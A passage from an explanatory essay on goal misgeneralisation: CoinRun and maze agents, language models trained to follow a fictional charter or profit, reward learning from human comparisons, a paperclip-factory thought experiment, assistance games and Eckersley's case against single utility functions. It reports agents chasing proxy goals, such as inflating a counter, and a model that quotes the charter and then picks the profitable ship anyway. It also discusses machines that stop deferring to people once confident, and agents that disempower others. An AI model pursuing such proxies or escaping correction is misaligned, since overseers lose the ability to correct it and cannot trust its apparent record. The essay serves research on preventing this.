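Two other games produced similar results. In one, the researchers trained a mouse to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designer meant, because "find yellow things" and "find lines" had earned the same reward. In the other game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the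 keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Keys had been a means to a reward, as steel is for a paperclip maximiser, and the agent kept pursuing them when they no longer helped.

To distinguish such behaviour from incompetence, the team applied the method that Orseau and his colleagues had developed for telling agents from devices to simulated paths on a grid. A path that headed efficiently for the goal's old position had a probability of more than 99.9 per cent of coming from an agent with a goal. The probability was about 7 per cent for a path from a policy that had only memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

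### How training breaks a tie

Amin and Singh's maze agent took the same path whether or not it valued a second square. Langosco and colleagues point out that trainers face a similar ambiguity. While the coin always lay at the right-hand end, any given policy earned the same total from a reward for the coin as from a reward for reaching the end, so training could not favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training there may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in other environments.

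Something besides reward must then decide which goal the agent learns. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this. They treat a system as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only the weight of each, meaning how often the system uses it. Policy *i* has a score *η*ᵢ, and its weight *w*ᵢ is *e* raised to the power *η*ᵢ, divided by the total for all the policies. Training changes the score at the rate

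*w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the mixture),

where *r*ᵢ is the policy's own average reward in training. Barzdukas and his co-authors prove that any policy with less than the highest reward dies out. Among policies tied for the highest reward, one that starts with a larger weight keeps increasing its lead.

Suppose an agent begins with these three policies:

| Policy | Reward in training | Weight at the start | Weight later | Weight later still |
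|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wander about | 0 | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Run to the end | 10 | 40% | 72% | 84% |
| Fetch the coin | 10 | 20% | 20% | 14% |

Fetching the coin earns exactly as much as running to the end, but its weight eventually falls because it started out smaller.

The team also built a language model that answered multiple-choice questions either as "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, or as "Bob", who did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions, in training that included no B questions. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 to 0 per cent on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from their labels. The researchers designed this model to fail, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not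 how common they are.

The policies an agent starts with may come from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in turn. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in the mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. When they gave each object a single score, the scores predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. The agents' choices therefore roughly fitted a utility function, although they had never had to choose between two objects in training.

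The agents kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. Reversing the order of the stages could also change their final preferences. They tended to generalise by shape more than by colour, whereas Langosco's mouse preferred an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to predict which feature an agent will follow.

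### Ships, a charter and profit

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) have since created the same kind of tie in language models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, they had models choose which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. A model could follow the rules of a fictional charter or choose the most profitable ship.

The team first trained a model on documents about dispatchers with one of these motives. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same ship. In some versions, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Finally, they tested the models on voyages where the charter and profit required different ships.

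| Motive in the documents | Examples | Test choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

The documents could determine which of the two goals was learned, but a few examples could override them. Altering 2 per cent of the levels in CoinRun helped because the altered levels favoured the intended goal, but here the same share of examples favoured the other goal and so did damage.

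In conversation, the two models trained on charter documents recalled the rules about equally well and endorsed them at similar rates, so asking them about the charter would not have revealed the difference.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues gave examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. A model given unrelated documents followed the other two rules in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for a model given documents about the whole charter. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised the figure only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

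The charter documents had much less effect when the researchers trained a model by rewarding correct choices instead of having it imitate them. When the model was allowed to write out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

### What each way of giving a goal leaves open

A designer can give a system a goal in at least five ways. Each can leave the system with more than one goal to choose from:

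| What the designer provides | Example | Two goals that may both fit |
|---|---|---|
| A written objective | "Maximise paperclips" | Clips ever made, or clips in existence |
| A reward signal | A point for each clip that passes a counter | Making clips, or raising the count |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of a skilled worker | Making clips, or copying the worker, mistakes included |
| Comparisons | A person picks the better of two recordings | Making clips, or making recordings that look good |
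| Written principles | "Make useful clips and don't waste steel" | Different balances between usefulness and waste |

Designers can combine methods so that one fills the gaps in another. For example, a recording of a robot arm carrying a cup round a table doesn't show whether the arm was avoiding the table or just taking a convenient path. *Masked IRL* (2025) adds a spoken or written instruction to such demonstrations. But instructions can be vague too. When the researchers left out part of each instruction, such as what the robot should do about the table, their method used the demonstrations to recover the full instruction with 76.4 per cent accuracy.

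Developers often train language models on human comparisons. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and software finds a reward function that explains the choices. The software needs a rule for how people choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines two such rules.

The usual rule is that people tend to pick whichever piece has the higher total reward:

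*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(total reward of *x* − total reward of *y*)).

Knox and colleagues propose replacing total reward with regret, so that people tend to pick the piece with less of it. If every action has a certain result, then

regret = value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position),

where the value of a position is the most reward anyone could collect from there. Suppose one recording shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing so far, so it has the higher total reward. The second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

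If people judge by total reward, even endless comparisons may not identify the reward function. Knox and his co-authors prove this for three kinds of case:

- Risk. A safe option is worth 0, and a gamble offers an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who always picks the higher total ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.
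- Length. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between pieces of equal length. If each step towards a destination costs 1, the best policy is to arrive quickly. Adding 2 makes each step worth 1, and the best policy is never to arrive.
- Delay. If each piece is a single step, the comparisons don't show how much to discount later rewards. Three clips two steps from now are better than one clip now if each step takes a tenth off their value, but worse if each step halves it.

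The problem with risk arises only when people make no mistakes, because how often they made mistakes would show how far apart the rewards are. The problem with delay matters for language models because the best-known systems trained this way compare single steps.

If people judge pieces of behaviour by regret, unlimited comparisons always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This is because a piece of behaviour has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the highest-ranked pieces show which actions are optimal in each situation. Regret also predicted people's choices better in the team's experiment with human volunteers.

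The theorem holds only if people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is harder in fields they know little about. It also applies only to the environment where the comparisons take place. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end have the same optimal policies, so even endless comparisons could not distinguish the two rewards.

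*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to make people's choices fit the rule the software assumes, for example by training people. This may help identify the reward function, but makes the designer responsible for teaching people how to judge.

Some developers now publish the principles they want their models to follow. Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (January 2026) that Anthropic was publishing a new "constitution" meant to teach its model how to think as well as what to do. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that teaching the principles behind the behaviour can work better. Documents about the constitution improved its models' results even on tests that looked nothing like the documents.

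Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training a model on documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. On the paper's more realistic tests, documents about well-behaved AI led to much the same results as those about badly behaved AI. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, so the conflicting results may partly reflect differences in documents and later training.

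### A perfect record in a paperclip factory

Suppose a designer wants a machine that makes paperclips and tries two of these methods in the same factory. The machine can make up to 500 clips an hour, and every shift lasts eight hours. Finished clips travel along a straight belt past a counter.

With the first method, the machine earns a point whenever the counter registers a clip. After training, it works 1,000 test shifts and scores the maximum of 4,000 points on every one. Each clip passes the counter only once, so a machine whose goal is to make clips and one whose goal is a high count would both get this score. In a factory with a circular belt, the first machine would still make 4,000 clips a shift, but the second might make a few hundred and keep sending them past the counter.

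With the second method, the designer compares pairs of one-hour recordings and tends to prefer the one with more clips. Software then fits a reward function in which each working hour earns the number of clips made plus a constant *c*. Every value of *c* fits the comparisons equally well, because it adds the same amount to the reward for both recordings.

Suppose the software happens to set *c* to −600. A full hour's work is then worth −100 and an idle hour −600. A machine that can't leave before the end of its shift will still make 500 clips an hour, so it also has a perfect record after 1,000 shifts. If a new factory lets it switch itself off, it will do so at once, because being off is worth 0. With *c* at 0, it would have kept working.

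The designer can still learn from these records that both machines are skilled at making clips. The designer can also rule out any goal that would have led to fewer clips on any of those shifts, unless the machine was hiding it. If future shifts are like the tests, each machine will probably fail on fewer than 0.3 per cent of them, because a machine that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 perfect shifts.

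But the records don't show what either machine would do with a circular belt or an off switch. One shift with a circular belt would test whether the first machine's goal is clips or a high count. For the second method, the designer could compare an hour of work with an hour switched off. If an hour with 100 clips is better than an hour switched off, *c* must be greater than −100, and the machine would have a reason to keep working. Neither test would show whether either machine's goal requires clips that can hold paper, as long as every clip the factory makes can.

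### Keeping the machine unsure

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch what the person does, ask questions and let the person stop it.

Suppose a machine is 60 per cent sure that its owner wants smaller clips. Making them is worth 10 if the machine is right and −10 if it is wrong. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine asks first, and the owner stops it when it is wrong, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

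The usual objection is that the machine eventually stops being uncertain. In this example, asking gains 10 times the chance that the machine is wrong. If asking also loses 0.1, the machine will stop asking once it is more than 99 per cent sure. That is harmless if it has the right goal, but the right goal may not be among the possibilities it considers, or it may misunderstand how its owner makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards implies that more observation might not correct such a misunderstanding. The machine could become confident in the wrong goal and then have no reason to let anyone stop it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

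A designer could prevent the machine from ever becoming very sure. But the machine would then ignore good evidence and be less useful, because it would keep asking about small clips even after a thousand identical answers.

### More varied training and a look inside

Varying the training levels solved much of the problem in CoinRun, but the designer has to know what to vary and by how much. Langosco's team also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small area around that corner, the mouse still tended to head for the corner. The area had to be quite large before it reliably went for the cheese.

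Software can help find levels where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls "distinguishing" levels. The paper proposes training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest, such as one where it runs past a moved coin. But the software can't choose a level that its generator never produces. In the 2023 CoinRun paper, an agent instead kept learning in levels with moved coins, without being told which behaviour earned a reward. In one situation where the standard agent got stuck, this agent turned back for the coin.

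Designers could also examine a system's internals, if they look at the part that controls its behaviour. The CoinRun agent had one network component that chose its moves and another, the critic, that estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. An engineer who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, but the agent ran through it.

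### Doing without a single utility function

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single utility function. His argument draws on work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that plausible principles for comparing populations can contradict one another. One such contradiction works as follows:

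1. Start with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding a group of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living, doesn't make the population worse.
2. If the added group is large enough, a population of the same total size in which everyone has a welfare of 2 is at least as good.
3. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is an improvement.
4. Yet the original 1,000 people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 3.

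The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original one, and the fourth contradicts this. A utility function ranks every population, so it must violate at least one of these principles. Learning the function from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem, because the result would still be a complete ranking.

Eckersley's first alternative is to leave some outcomes unranked, as Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences do. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would determine it by transitivity.

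His other suggestion is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one principle must have a 25 per cent or greater chance of being broken. For a cycle of *n* steps, the minimum is 1/*n*. Such a system could act when one option was clearly the most likely to be best, and ask a person when none was.

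Some philosophers would give up one of the principles instead. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which one to give up. But uncertainty alone doesn't remove the single utility function, because if a machine assigns probabilities to several utility functions and maximises their weighted average, that average is itself a utility function. Eckersley's proposal therefore depends on the rule the machine uses when it is unsure.

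He also conjectures that powerful agents whose goals are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents whose goals are uncertain won't do so unless those others probably threaten a wide range of goals. He has not proved either conjecture. The second would offer little protection from a machine that was unsure only whether to make paperclips or staples, because anyone who wanted the steel for something else would threaten both goals.
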